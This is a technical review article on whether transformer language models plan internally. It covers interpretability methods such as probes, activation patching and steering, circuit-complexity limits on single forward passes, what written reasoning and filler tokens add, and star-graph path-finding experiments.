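# Do Transformers Plan? Evidence on Internal Planning, Unwritten Reasoning and Written Reasoning

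## What counts as planning, and how researchers look for it inside a transformer

A transformer is a neural network that processes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) through a fixed stack of layers. Nearly all of today's large language models are transformers, but transformers can also learn to play chess or find a path through a maze. A language model learns mainly by predicting the next token in existing text, and it generates text the same way, one token at a time.

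A transformer's output often looks planned. A couplet ends on the right rhyme, or a program sets up a variable that it doesn't need until twenty lines later. Researchers disagree about why. Some think the network works out steps and subgoals internally before it writes. Others think it has learned from a vast amount of human-planned text which continuation tends to fit, and so produces much the same output without a plan. Telling the two apart requires some knowledge of how the network computes, and a definition of planning that a network could fail to meet.

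### From tokens to a prediction

A language model treats the probability of a text as a chain of next-token predictions. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write this as a product:

$$P(\text{text}) = \prod_{k=1}^{n} P(\text{token } k \mid \text{all tokens before } k)$$

Each factor comes from one forward pass, a run through all the layers that produces a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The software draws one token from that distribution, appends it to the text and runs the network again.

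At the start of a pass, the network turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. Each layer then reads the vector at each position, computes something from it and adds the result back. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream. At any depth, it is the sum of the original token vector and everything earlier layers have added, so information stays in it until a later layer removes it. The numbers the network computes during the pass are called its activations.

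A layer has two parts. The attention block consists of several heads that work in parallel, and their job is to move information: a head picks out relevant positions in the text so far and copies something from their streams into the current one. The feed-forward block then works on each position separately. For position $i$ and layer $l$, leaving out some rescaling:

$$x_i^{\text{mid}} = x_i^{l-1} + \text{Attention}(x_1^{l-1},\dots,x_i^{l-1}), \qquad x_i^{l} = x_i^{\text{mid}} + \text{FeedForward}(x_i^{\text{mid}})$$

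After the last layer, a final matrix converts the stream at the last position into a score for each possible token, and these scores are then converted into probabilities. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 96 layers. Elhage and colleagues also describe a transformer with no layers, which can learn only which token tends to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack", so anything more has to come from the layers.

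Each position in the text can attend only to itself and earlier positions. A vector computed at the end of a question therefore remains available for every token the model writes afterwards. In principle, that vector could already encode a word that comes much later, and the model could use it to choose the tokens in between. This makes internal planning possible in a system that writes one token at a time. But the number of layers is fixed, which limits how many computations can follow one another within a single pass.

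### Latent and written reasoning, explicit and approximated planning

In latent reasoning, the network computes intermediate steps in its activations without writing them out. In written reasoning, also called a chain of thought or a scratchpad, the model writes steps as text before its answer. Written steps are easier to inspect, but they also change the computation, because each one becomes part of the input and the next pass can use it from the bottom layer onward.

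Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *What's the plan?*, calling planning "implicit" when the plan is in hidden activations and "explicit" when the model outputs it. This usage is common, but it doesn't distinguish working out a plan from merely behaving as if one had, a difference that can arise in both cases. So below, "explicit planning" instead means representing a goal, deriving steps from it, and using those steps to choose the current output, whether or not any of this appears as text.

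Suppose a traveller has to be at a conference abroad in the middle of May. The consulate needs three weeks to issue a visa and has no free appointments until the second week of April, so the traveller books the first one available and leaves the hotel for later. This is explicit planning, because the traveller derives the steps when making the choice. An experienced travel agent who has handled hundreds of such trips might say "visa first" at once. This is approximated planning, which means choosing well through learned associations, without deriving the steps at the time of choice. Both methods lead to the same advice on an ordinary trip, but the advice can differ on an unusual one, such as when the consulate wants to see a hotel booking before it accepts an application. Even then, behaviour is an imperfect guide to which method was used, since the agent may have met that case too, and a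 traveller who does derive the steps can make a mistake.

Planning is hierarchical when a goal splits into subgoals and each subgoal governs several lower-level steps. The trip's goal splits into a visa, a flight and a hotel, each with its own steps. The visa, for example, requires a form, a photograph and an appointment. If the traveller learns that no visa is necessary, they can drop all three of those steps at once but still need the hotel. Hierarchy is separate from explicitness, because a person can derive a flat list of steps, or follow a memorised checklist that has headings without deriving anything.

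### Five conditions

Evidence of internal planning can be stronger or weaker, and much of the disagreement comes from studies that use the same word for different amounts of it. Five conditions, roughly in order of difficulty, make the differences visible:

1. Future content is readable from the activations before the model writes it.
2. That content causes the later output.
3. It also shapes the output that comes before it.
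4. The network compares alternatives.
5. The network splits a goal into subgoals that govern lower-level steps.

*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) distinguishes between what a network encodes and what it uses. A position in the text has a "planning-compatible representation" if a classifier can recover a later word from it substantially better than from other positions. The position is a "causally active planning site" if replacing its activation with one from a run aimed at a different rhyme substantially redirects what the model writes.

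Conditions 2 and 3 follow *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026). Their definition of forward planning requires an internal representation that causes the model to output a specific token or concept more than one step ahead. Backward planning requires the same representation to cause a context that "licenses" that token, meaning one that prepares for it. In their example, "The capital of Texas is Austin," a network may already represent Austin at the word "Texas", and removing that representation may stop "Austin" from appearing. But "is" would follow "Texas" anyway, so the case meets condition 2 and fails condition 3. Choosing "an" over "a" because "accountant" is coming would meet both.

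Other papers define these terms slightly differently. Maar and colleagues count it as forward planning when an earlier position encodes properties of a later token, and require a causal effect only for "successful" planning. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) look for an internal feature that points to a future token, and then suppress that feature. They count the case as planning only if the next token changes, at least one token on the way changes, and the future token disappears from the output. This is close to the first three conditions combined, but Hanna and Ameisen's standard is stricter, because words can change without making the goal any easier to reach. Maar and colleagues test directly whether the earlier words make the goal easier to reach. They remove the first line of a couplet and the final word of the second,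 let the model fill in the gap, and count how often it still produces the rhyme from the remaining words alone.

The fourth condition is based on work on game-playing agents. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) says that an agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts under their influence. The definitions for language models don't require evaluation, so a single fixed target word would satisfy them. Condition 4 requires that how each candidate word would turn out affects which one the model chooses, so having two candidates active at once is not enough. This is somewhat stricter than the wording of Bush and colleagues, who would also accept the repair of one bad plan as evidence of evaluation.

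Condition 5 is an addition based on the meaning of hierarchical planning, and it implies its own test. If a network represents "get the visa" as a subgoal, altering that representation should change its plans for the form, the photograph and the appointment together, but not for the hotel booking.

A model could meet the first three conditions with either explicit or approximated planning. For example, it could have learned to associate "accountant" with "an", so that representing the noun raises the score of "an". Evidence on the last two conditions would help much more to distinguish the two kinds of planning.

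### Probes, and why a readable future is weak evidence

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a piece of information from a network's activations. They run the model on many texts, record the activations at one layer and position, and fit the classifier to predict a label, such as the word the model goes on to write. If the probe does well on texts it did not see in training, the activations contain information that predicts the label.

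Hanna and Ameisen show that a probe can predict a future token from a model's activations even when the model isn't planning. Suppose a model always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. It needs only a rule for the next number, and it contains no goal and nothing that works towards one. When the model has just written 4, its activations encode the 4. A probe trained to predict the token three places ahead will learn that 4 goes with 10 and 6 goes with 12, and it can be right every time. It can do this because each number in the series determines the later ones, so a probe that has learned the series needs only the current number to predict them.

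Ordinary text is less regular, but the same problem arises. A probe can succeed by detecting a correlated property. In an example from *Beyond Decodability* (2026), a probe that seems to detect a word's grammatical category may only be recognising the word. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that the information can also be left over from earlier processing, with no later computation accessing it. Ma and Rui raise a version of this problem for rhymes, where attention may routinely carry the sound of the last word to the line break even if no later computation reads it there.

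Controls rule out some of these explanations. Bush and colleagues trained a second set of probes on the raw game position, to see how much a probe could work out by itself. Ma and Rui tested their probes on general text, where predictions eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies. Comparisons like these can show that a network has computed something about the future, but not whether it uses the result.

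Hanna and Ameisen tested whether activations that predict a later word also control it. They gave models the first sentence of a simple story and asked for a second that introduces a new animal. They then used probes to predict, from the activations at the last token of the prompt, which of the four most common animals would appear. For Llama-3 8B, an open model from Meta, the probes reached F1 scores (a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect) of 0.6 to 0.7 in every layer but the first. Hanna and Ameisen then replaced all the activations at that token, in every layer, with those from a prompt that had produced a different animal. In every model they tried, the second prompt's animal appeared less than 10% of the time, and in most cases the original animal stayed. The network could still draw on the rest of the prompt, so the result concerns only the position the probes read.

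A poor probe score is ambiguous too, because the information may be absent, or it may be present in a form that the probe cannot extract. A more powerful probe is more likely to extract it, but *Probing Classifiers* (2021) notes that such a probe may also infer features that the network itself never uses.

### Patching, ablation and steering

To test condition 2 once condition 1 is met, researchers have to change the network while it runs. In activation patching, they run the model on two inputs, copy an activation from one run into the other, and see whether the output changes accordingly. The effect is the difference between the output with the replacement and without it. In an example from Ferrando and colleagues, copying a feed-forward block's output into a second run flips the prediction from "Italy" to "France".

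According to *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), copying an activation from a normal run into a corrupted one tests whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying from the corrupted run into the normal one tests whether it is necessary to maintain it. The two tests can give different results, as in the guide's worked example, where three components are necessary but only one is sufficient. That component comes late in the chain, so its activation already contains what the others contributed.

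A successful patch shows that the activation can carry the relevant information to the output, but it may mislead if the copied vector carries several correlated things or puts the network into a state that never occurs naturally. Ma and Rui control for the cruder forms of these problems by inserting a vector of zeros and, separately, the activation from an unrelated sentence about the weather. If either had also produced the new rhyme, the patch would have shown only that the network is easy to disturb. A failed patch is weak evidence of absence, since the behaviour may depend on several sites jointly. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) calculates that, in idealised networks with the simplest kind of connection, patching one site at a time cannot detect 30.0% of the dimensions of a class of cubic functions with two sites, and 71.4% with five.

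Ablation removes a component or a direction of activation, often by setting it to zero or to its average, to test whether the model needs it for some behavior. Ferrando and colleagues describe a complication they call self-repair, in which other components may compensate for the missing one and make it look unnecessary. Ablation can also wrongly suggest that a component is needed for planning. A network that produces gibberish after an ablation has lost something, but not necessarily a plan. Nainani and colleagues put such cases in a "can't say" category, along with those in which the supposedly planned word was already in the prompt.

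Steering adds a vector to the residual stream to change the output in a chosen way. For rhymes, Maar and colleagues take the average activation over lines that end in one sound, subtract the average for another sound, multiply the difference by 1.5 and add the result at a single token. If steering at the end of the first line changes the last word of the second, the activation at that earlier position can control the later word. This does not show that the model relies on that activation to choose the word without steering.

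Position also matters. Jacopin (2026) points out in *Planning or Improvisation?* that an effect found only next to the word in question is compatible with improvisation, because the push may just bias the choice of that word. In Jacopin's tests, even random features usually had their greatest effect there. A push that has no effect doesn't rule out a plan either, since the plan may be in features the search didn't find. Researchers also have to choose how strong to make the push, and the best setting ranged from 1 to 25 across Jacopin's combinations of model and tools.

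### Feature circuits

Probes and patches require the researcher to guess beforehand what to look for. Feature circuits instead start with one output and trace its causes back through the network. Hanna and Ameisen use transcoders for this, which are auxiliary networks that learn to imitate a feed-forward block using a much larger set of units, only a few of them active at a time. Ideally each unit, or feature, stands for a single concept. Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most and the words it promotes. An algorithm then calculates how much each active feature directly raises the others and the final scores, which gives a graph from the input to the output.

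Such a graph can reveal an intermediate step that nobody had thought to probe for, and it shows the path from that step to the output. However, the algorithm holds the attention patterns fixed, so the graph shows what information moved between positions but not why attention went there. Transcoders only approximate the original blocks, and a concept that they fail to isolate will not appear in the graph. Each graph also explains only one output on one input, and its labels depend on human judgement. Hanna and Ameisen therefore check their circuits by switching features off or amplifying them, and they do the same to random features for comparison.

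No single intervention is enough to support a strong claim. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls for four results together: patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, a simpler replacement circuit preserves it, and the effect holds on new examples. Even all four results, if they concerned only one goal word, would support nothing beyond condition 3. To show that a network compares alternatives, researchers would have to find at least two candidate plans in the activations, change the predicted outcome of one, and see the choice move to the other.

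## What theory says one forward pass can compute, and what written steps add

Patching and ablation test what one trained network does. Complexity theory, which studies how much time, memory or circuitry a problem requires, addresses what any transformer could compute in a single forward pass, whatever its weights. If deriving a plan takes more steps in sequence than one pass can perform, a model that answers correctly without writing out intermediate steps must have found the answer some other way.

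### Eight links in three rounds

Suppose a prompt lists eight links in scrambled order, A→B, B→C and so on up to H→I, and asks which letter is eight links from A. The obvious method is to follow the links one at a time, which takes eight lookups, each depending on the result of the one before. In a transformer, a lookup that depends on another has to happen in a later layer, because the heads within a layer work in parallel. With one lookup per layer, a six-layer network would get only as far as G.

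Another method takes three rounds. At the start, each letter's record holds the letter one link ahead. In the first round, every letter goes to the letter in its record and copies what is stored there, so A now has C, C has E, E has G and G has I. The second round repeats the operation, which gives A the letter E and gives E the letter I. In the third round A goes to E and finds I. If $s_m(v)$ is the letter $m$ links ahead of $v$, each round computes

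$$s_{2m}(v) = s_m(s_m(v))$$

so the reach doubles every time. A chain of 64 links takes six rounds and a chain of 1,024 takes ten. The method does more work in total, since every letter performs a lookup in every round and most of the results go unused. But a transformer does that work in parallel anyway.

Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky study this saving in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024). In their k-hop task, the network starts from the last token of a sequence, finds the most recent earlier occurrence of that token, moves to the token that followed it, and repeats this k times. A transformer can do this with a number of layers proportional to log k. To argue that fewer layers are not enough, they relate transformer layers to rounds of communication among many computers with limited memory. This argument depends on the conjecture that such computers need on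 the order of log n rounds to decide whether a sparse graph with n nodes is connected.

Liu and colleagues describe a similar way to save steps in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022). A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed set of states that reads symbols one by one and changes state according to each. A transformer can instead combine the effects of neighbouring symbols in pairs, then combine the pairs, and so on, which takes about log T layers for T symbols. For some automata, a constant number of layers is enough. For example, a model can tell whether a lamp that started off is now on by counting the presses of its switch and checking whether the number is odd. They found that ordinary training can produce such shortcuts, but the learned shortcuts were often unreliable on inputs unlike the training data.

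The word "shortcut" can mislead here, because a network that doubles its reach still derives the answer from the links in the prompt. It doesn't rely on having learned that questions about A usually end in I. The definition of explicit planning doesn't require a network to derive steps one at a time or in order. A researcher who probed successive layers at A's position expecting B, C and D would instead find C, E and I. Finding E, the midpoint, would not be evidence of a subgoal, because the network computes the letter four links ahead for every letter, whatever the question asks.

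### Circuits of constant depth

Doubling lets a fixed number of layers handle large n, but not every n, because log n eventually exceeds any fixed number. Theorists make this limit precise by comparing transformers with Boolean circuits, which are networks of simple gates that turn input bits into an output bit. *Circuit Complexity of Hierarchical Knowledge Tracing and Implications for Log-Precision Transformers* (2026) defines a circuit's depth as the length of the longest path from an input bit to the output, so depth counts the operations that must run in sequence.

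The class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of constant depth can solve with threshold gates. A threshold gate can take any number of inputs and outputs 1 if at least a certain number of them are 1. There is one circuit for each input length n, and the number of gates may grow with n, but no faster than a polynomial such as n² or n³. TC⁰ includes nontrivial problems, such as adding n numbers.

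Merrill and Sabharwal proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022) that a transformer with a fixed number of layers stays within TC⁰ if its numbers have a precision of order log n bits. Their proof replaces the network layer by layer. A function of so few bits has only polynomially many possible inputs, so a shallow circuit can store all the answers in a table. Attention also has to sum over up to n positions, which a threshold circuit can do approximately in some constant depth $d_\oplus$. A transformer with $d$ layers then becomes a circuit of depth

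$$3 + (9 + 2d_\oplus)\,d$$

This formula doesn't depend on the input length. For GPT-3, which has 96 layers, it gives $867 + 192\,d_\oplus$.

The precision assumption is mild. It allows enough bits to tell positions apart, about 20 for a million tokens, and the number grows with the input. With a constant number of bits, the network falls into a smaller class called AC⁰, whose gates can compute AND and OR but can't count. The result also assumes that the weights stay the same for all input lengths. The first version of the proof allowed an unrelated circuit for each length, which is more freedom than a trained model has. Later versions require a simple procedure that generates all the circuits, and *A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers* (2022) gives the tightest version. The result holds up well for variants of the architecture too. According to an August 2026 overview, *On the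 Expressive Power of Transformers*, essentially all known results on transformers without written reasoning place them inside TC⁰.

### Which limits are proved

To turn "inside TC⁰" into "cannot solve this problem", one has to know that the problem lies outside TC⁰. Usually nobody does. The relevant classes form a ladder:

| Class | What it allows | A typical problem |
|---|---|---|
| TC⁰ | constant depth, threshold gates | adding n numbers |
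| NC¹ | depth of order log n, gates with two inputs | evaluating a Boolean formula |
| L | an algorithm with memory of order log n | deciding whether two nodes in a graph are connected |
| NL | the same memory, plus lucky guesses | the same, when links run only one way |
| P | an algorithm that takes polynomial time | computing the output of a given circuit |

Each class includes those above it, and most theorists believe that each is larger than the one before it, but no one has proved this for any of them. *Let Me Think!* (2025) therefore relies on the common conjecture that L is not contained in TC⁰ to conclude that a transformer of fixed depth and polynomial size can't directly decide whether two nodes in an arbitrary graph are connected. The limit on evaluating formulas also depends on an unproved assumption, that TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹.

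Some of these limits don't depend on unproven conjectures. Fixed-depth transformers with logarithmic precision can solve only problems in L, which is provably smaller than PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with polynomial memory. Deciding whether an arbitrary level of Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, has a solution is among the hardest problems in PSPACE, so no such transformer can do it for levels of every size. With constant precision, fixed-depth transformers can't even tell whether the number of 1s in a long input is odd, because AC⁰ circuits can't.

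AI systems settled several famous problems in complexity theory in the autumn of 2026, but none of the results below decides whether TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹ or L. In June, *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (2026) called it a central open problem to find an explicit function that needs more than polynomially many gates in a constant-depth threshold circuit. The theory results in the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) include a proof that an algorithm with logarithmic memory can decide nothing more by making random choices. This result concerns L but not its relation to TC⁰. *Short Point Lists for CNFs and Stronger Constant-Depth Circuit Hardness* (2026) recounts how an OpenAI paper improved the known limits on depth-three circuits, but those circuits have no threshold gates.

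In November, Anthropic and OpenAI proved VP ≠ VNP, a counterpart of P ≠ NP for circuits that add and multiply numbers. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains in *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, that the proof does not provide a technique for separating the traditional complexity classes.

Researchers had used the exponential-time hypothesis since 1999 to derive other hardness results. It held that every algorithm for 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, takes exponential time. OpenAI refuted it in October, as Fortnow reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). The limits on transformers don't depend on that hypothesis, but they depend on other conjectures with a similar standing, so the refutation is a reason for some caution about them.

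### What written steps add

Written steps get around the fixed depth by feeding each result back into the first layer. In the chain example, the model can write B, then use the next pass to look up C. It reaches I after eight passes, with one lookup in each, so even a very shallow network can do it. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) credits Feng and colleagues (2023) with showing that the extra sequential steps let a model solve some problems that would be intractable at fixed depth.

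How much written steps help depends on how their number grows with the input length n. Merrill and Sabharwal distinguish three cases in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023). When the number of steps grows as log n, which means ten or a small multiple of ten for a thousand-token prompt, the upper limit on what the model can compute rises only from TC⁰ to L. The model still can't decide connectivity in graphs with one-way links, unless L equals NL.

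A number of steps proportional to n adds more, letting the model recognise every regular language, meaning every pattern that a finite automaton can recognise, because it can write down the automaton's state after each symbol. With polynomially many steps, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P, given certain details of how the network masks and normalises its activations. These problems include finding a shortest path through a graph, but not solving Sokoban, unless P equals PSPACE.

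*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li et al., 2024) gives a more direct construction, in which a transformer with T written steps can simulate any circuit with T gates. Each pass looks up the outputs that feed the next gate, computes that gate's output and writes it as a token. At constant precision, this proves outright that written steps add power. At logarithmic precision, the conclusion again depends on a conjecture, here that TC⁰ is smaller than the class of problems that polynomial-size circuits can solve.

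They also trained transformers on problems of this kind, including one where the network has to combine a series of permutations of five items, like following a cup through a long series of shuffles. This problem is as hard as any in NC¹, so no fixed number of layers should be enough for series of every length. Without written steps, accuracy mostly stayed at about 20%, the same as guessing a number from 1 to 5. Writing out the partial results improved accuracy greatly, especially in networks with few layers. The failure without steps fits the theory but doesn't confirm it, because a network can also fail to learn something that its layers could compute.

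### Filler tokens and extra layers

Suppose the model writes eight meaningless dots before its answer instead of B, C, D and so on. These filler tokens, also called padding or pause tokens, give it eight more positions at which to compute. But the dots are the same whatever the model has computed, so they carry no result from the last layer back to the first. A network whose layers allow two rounds of doubling can follow four links, and filler tokens don't add a third round.

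Filler tokens add room for parallel work. To find out whether any two numbers in a list add up to 100, a model could check a different pair at each filler position, all at the same time. Merrill and Sabharwal proved in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025) that fixed-depth transformers with polynomially many filler tokens can solve exactly the problems in TC⁰. Earlier results had shown only that they can't solve problems outside TC⁰. The new result implies that if L turned out to lie inside TC⁰, contrary to conjecture, some fixed-depth transformer with enough filler could decide connectivity in graphs of every size.

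The proof concerns an idealised network, described in *Looped Transformers* (2026), that spreads attention evenly over the highest-scoring positions and has no positional embeddings, the vectors that usually mark each token's position. *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (2025) reaches TC⁰ by another construction, which uses positional encodings, and proves that filler adds power at constant precision too. Whether filler improves the scores of real models depends on the model and its training, and has to be tested empirically.

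Extra layers add computing power that filler tokens cannot. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) shows that a transformer whose number of layers grows with log n can decide whether one node in a graph is connected to another, even when links run only one way. It does this by repeatedly doubling the length of the paths it can detect, since one node can reach another within 2m links if it can reach some third node within m links and that node can reach the other within m. By contrast, log n steps of written reasoning are not enough for the same problem unless L equals NL. An extra layer updates every position at once, while an extra written step adds a single token. The added depth can also come from running the same layers repeatedly. With polynomially many filler tokens, repeating layers on the order of log n times lets transformers solve exactly the problems in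 TC¹, the counterpart of TC⁰ with logarithmic depth.

The log-depth result also gives a figure for networks of a definite size. For any number of layers $d$, some transformer decides connectivity on every graph with up to

$$2^{(d-20)/2}$$

nodes. With 40 layers that is 1,024 nodes, and with 96 it is about 275 billion, far more than would fit in any prompt. The construction uses some attention heads that can look at later positions, which ordinary language models lack, but extra positions after the input can make up for this. So when a large model fails to find a path through a graph of fifty nodes without writing anything down, the number of layers alone is unlikely to be the reason.

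### Weights that exist and weights that training finds

All of these theorems concern what some setting of the weights could do. An upper limit such as TC⁰ applies to the worst case. Each network of fixed depth will fail on some inputs, perhaps very long or unusual ones, but it may still be right on nearly everything users ask. A lower limit such as the one for connectivity guarantees that suitable weights exist, but not that gradient descent, the usual training method, will find them.

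*Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity, But Only with the Right Data* (2025) examines that gap for simplified transformers. When most of the training graphs had paths short enough for the network's layers to cover, the network learned an algorithm for determining whether two nodes are connected. When too many had longer paths, it learned to guess from how many links each node had. Well-linked nodes tend to be connected to each other, so on many graphs the guesses would match the algorithm's answers.

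## Path-finding experiments in which the required depth is known

To measure how many steps a network learns to carry out in one forward pass, researchers need problems that require a known number of steps and that it can't solve more often than chance without taking those steps. Most of the work uses star graphs.

A star graph has a source in the middle and several branches of equal length. For example, a source S might have the branches S-A-B-C, S-D-E-F and S-G-H-I. The prompt lists the nine links in random order, such as EF, SG, BC, SD, HI, AB, GH, DE, SA, and then gives F as the target. The model must name the first node after S on the path to F without writing anything else first.

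The answer is D, and the easiest way to find it is to start from F. Only one link contains F, and it leads to E. The other link at E leads to D, and D is linked to S. Each lookup needs the result of the one before. A network could also work forwards from S, but it would have to follow all three branches until one reached F. A model that has learned only to name a neighbour of S will choose among A, D and G, and be right one time in three.

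A, D and G each have one link to S and one link outwards, and their branches are equally long, so the structure near S doesn't reveal the answer. The labels change from graph to graph and the order of the links is random, so names and positions don't help either. *Not All Thinking is Created Equal* (2026) found that, on less regular graphs, transformers trained to answer directly relied substantially on how many links led into each candidate.

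### Failure under next-token training

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, used star graphs as a minimal test of look-ahead. Their models had to write the whole path, S D E F. In standard training, known as teacher forcing, a model predicts each token of the correct answer given all the correct tokens before it. When it predicts E, its input already includes D, so it only needs to find the link that leads outwards from D. It can learn to produce E and F this way without using the target. They call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its trainer's involuntary cues.

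That leaves D as the only token that requires look-ahead, and it is very hard to learn on its own. A network that gets all but one of the lookups right still ends up at an unrelated node, and its answer is no better than a guess. Partial progress therefore gives gradient descent no signal to follow. Bachmann and Nagarajan prove that, under certain assumptions, a learner with $c$ candidate operations for each of $l$ steps needs time that grows as $c^l$.

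Bachmann and Nagarajan trained small transformers, the pretrained language model GPT-2 Large, and Mamba, which is not a transformer. The models could fit up to 200,000 training graphs perfectly, yet on new graphs of the same shape they chose a branch at random. To check for the cheat, Bachmann and Nagarajan supplied a random neighbour of the source as the first step. In nearly all settings, the models then followed that branch to its end almost every time, whether or not it led to the target. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) reported the same pattern during training. The models learned to predict the later nodes through the cheat, while their accuracy on the first node of new graphs stayed at chance.

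Two changes to the training showed that the task itself was not the obstacle. When the models had to write the path backwards, as F E D S, even small models learned it, because each node then has only one possible successor. Bachmann and Nagarajan also hid the earlier answer tokens during training, which makes the cheat impossible. Most models then failed to fit even the training data, but some learned the easier graphs and did well on new graphs.

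Later work confirmed both the failure and its dependence on the training objective. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) again found that models trained on next-token prediction performed at chance. *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025) compared six training objectives on graphs with five branches and paths of length five. Only the models that also learned to predict the order of upcoming tokens reached perfect accuracy.

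### Success when training mixes shallow and deep problems

Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, got much better results by changing the training data. They used general networks of one-way links as well as star-shaped ones, and asked the model only for the next node on a path to the goal. They measured difficulty by look-ahead, which is roughly the number of steps a model must search before it can tell the right path from the wrong ones. Their main model had six layers and trained on 883 million examples with up to 41 nodes.

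Random training graphs rarely required long searches, and the model trained on them was 93% accurate at a look-ahead of four but only 26% accurate at five. Saparov and colleagues then built a balanced training set in which every look-ahead from 1 to 20 was equally common and simple heuristics didn't work. A model trained on this set was nearly perfect at every look-ahead. Another model, trained only on look-aheads up to 12, could also solve problems with look-aheads of 13 and 14, but no higher.

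A mixture of depths probably helps because it provides partial credit, which is missing when every problem is deep. Once a network has learned to search two steps, it already gets some answers right and needs only a small extension of the same computation to search three.

Unlike ordinary language models, these models could attend to later positions in the prompt, though a variant without this ability showed a similar trend with size. As the graphs grew towards 50 nodes, fewer of the 14 training runs at each size learned the task. Larger models, with up to 60 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), did not reliably need less training on graphs of 31 nodes.

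Letting the model search in writing removed the need for extra layers. In one version, the model saw the nodes that a search had visited so far and had to choose the next one, going back whenever it reached a dead end. Three layers were enough for every graph size that Saparov and colleagues tried, but learning still became harder as the graphs grew, and bigger models gave no advantage once the researchers accounted for the compute used to train them.

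### Discovering a strategy and executing it

Saparov and colleagues showed that a transformer can search many steps deep, but their training data let it learn to do so gradually. In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) tested whether a model can find the strategy without such help. They trained each model on star graphs of a single depth and asked only for the first node. This rules out the Clever Hans cheat, because the answer contains no later nodes, but the model still gets no credit for partial progress.

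Xu and colleagues define depth as the number of links from source to target, so the example with S and F has a depth of three. They left out depth two, where the answer is simply the node next to the target. At each depth they tried graphs with 2, 3, 4, 5 and 10 branches, and they moved on to the next depth only if the model beat chance on at least one of these.

The smallest model was a transformer with 1.6 million parameters, eight layers and one attention head per layer, trained from scratch on 100,000 graphs. The others were pretrained language models. Xu and colleagues trained most of them further on the task (fine-tuning), but OpenAI did not offer fine-tuning for GPT-5.4. The researchers tested GPT-5.4 with its written reasoning switched off, both with and without three solved examples in the prompt.

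| Model | Preparation | Greatest depth above chance |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer with 1.6 million parameters | trained from scratch | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | fine-tuned | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | fine-tuned | 4 |
| Qwen3-8B | fine-tuned | 4 |
| Qwen3-32B | fine-tuned | 5 |
| GPT-4o | fine-tuned | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | no examples | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | three examples in the prompt | 7 |

The Chinese company Alibaba makes the Qwen models, and the number at the end of each model's name is its size in billions of parameters. Qwen3-32B is about 20,000 times as large as the small transformer, and it managed two more steps.

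The last column needs careful reading, because "above chance" is a low bar. Xu and colleagues first convert accuracy on graphs with $k$ branches into a skill score:

$$\text{skill} = \frac{\text{accuracy} - 1/k}{1 - 1/k}$$

Skill is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect performance. With three branches, a model that is right two thirds of the time has a skill of 0.5. A depth counts as reached if, for at least one number of branches, the model scores so high that a guesser would do as well no more than once in 100,000 tests. With ten branches and 100 test graphs, 26 correct answers are enough, whereas a guesser would average 10.

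GPT-5.4 with examples therefore does not reliably solve seven-step graphs. Its average skill was 0.82 at five steps and 0.63 at six, and at eight it no longer beat chance. Without examples, its skill at six steps with ten branches was 0.17, or 25 correct answers out of 100, and one more correct answer would have raised its entry in the table from five to six. The fine-tuned models, by contrast, mostly went from near-perfect performance straight to guessing, though not always in an orderly way. Qwen3-32B solved five-step graphs with four and five branches but was at chance with two, three and ten, so luck in the individual training run may also play a part.

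The small transformer still failed at depth four when it had 16 or 32 layers, although the theory of logarithmic depth suggests that far fewer would be enough. Graph size doesn't explain the failures, because GPT-4o failed on six-step graphs with two branches and 13 nodes but solved three-step graphs with ten branches and 31 nodes.

The small transformer's learning curves show that it first learned to name any neighbour of the source, which brought it to chance level. At depth three, its accuracy on new graphs then jumped to nearly 100%. At depth four, its accuracy on new graphs never made this jump, and the model went on to memorise its training graphs. The success at depth three is compatible with Bachmann and Nagarajan's result, although Xu and colleagues present it as a contradiction. Bachmann and Nagarajan measured first-node accuracy on graphs whose branches had four nodes each, and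 the small transformer also failed at that depth.

Models could carry out a strategy at depths where they could not discover it. Qwen3-32B stayed at chance when trained directly on six-step graphs, but after training only on five-step graphs, it performed above chance on graphs of up to eight steps. When models erred beyond their training depth, they often named a node on the correct branch but too far from the source, as one would expect if the network traces back from the target and runs out of steps. Such answers made up 95% of Qwen2.5-7B's errors.

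Xu and colleagues also trained models to write out the backtracking, so that the answer to the example becomes F E D. The Qwen models learned this within about 20 training updates and were nearly perfect even at 20 steps, the greatest depth tried. This written task is much easier than the one Saparov and colleagues set, because a model working back from the end of a branch never has to choose between links or remember dead ends.

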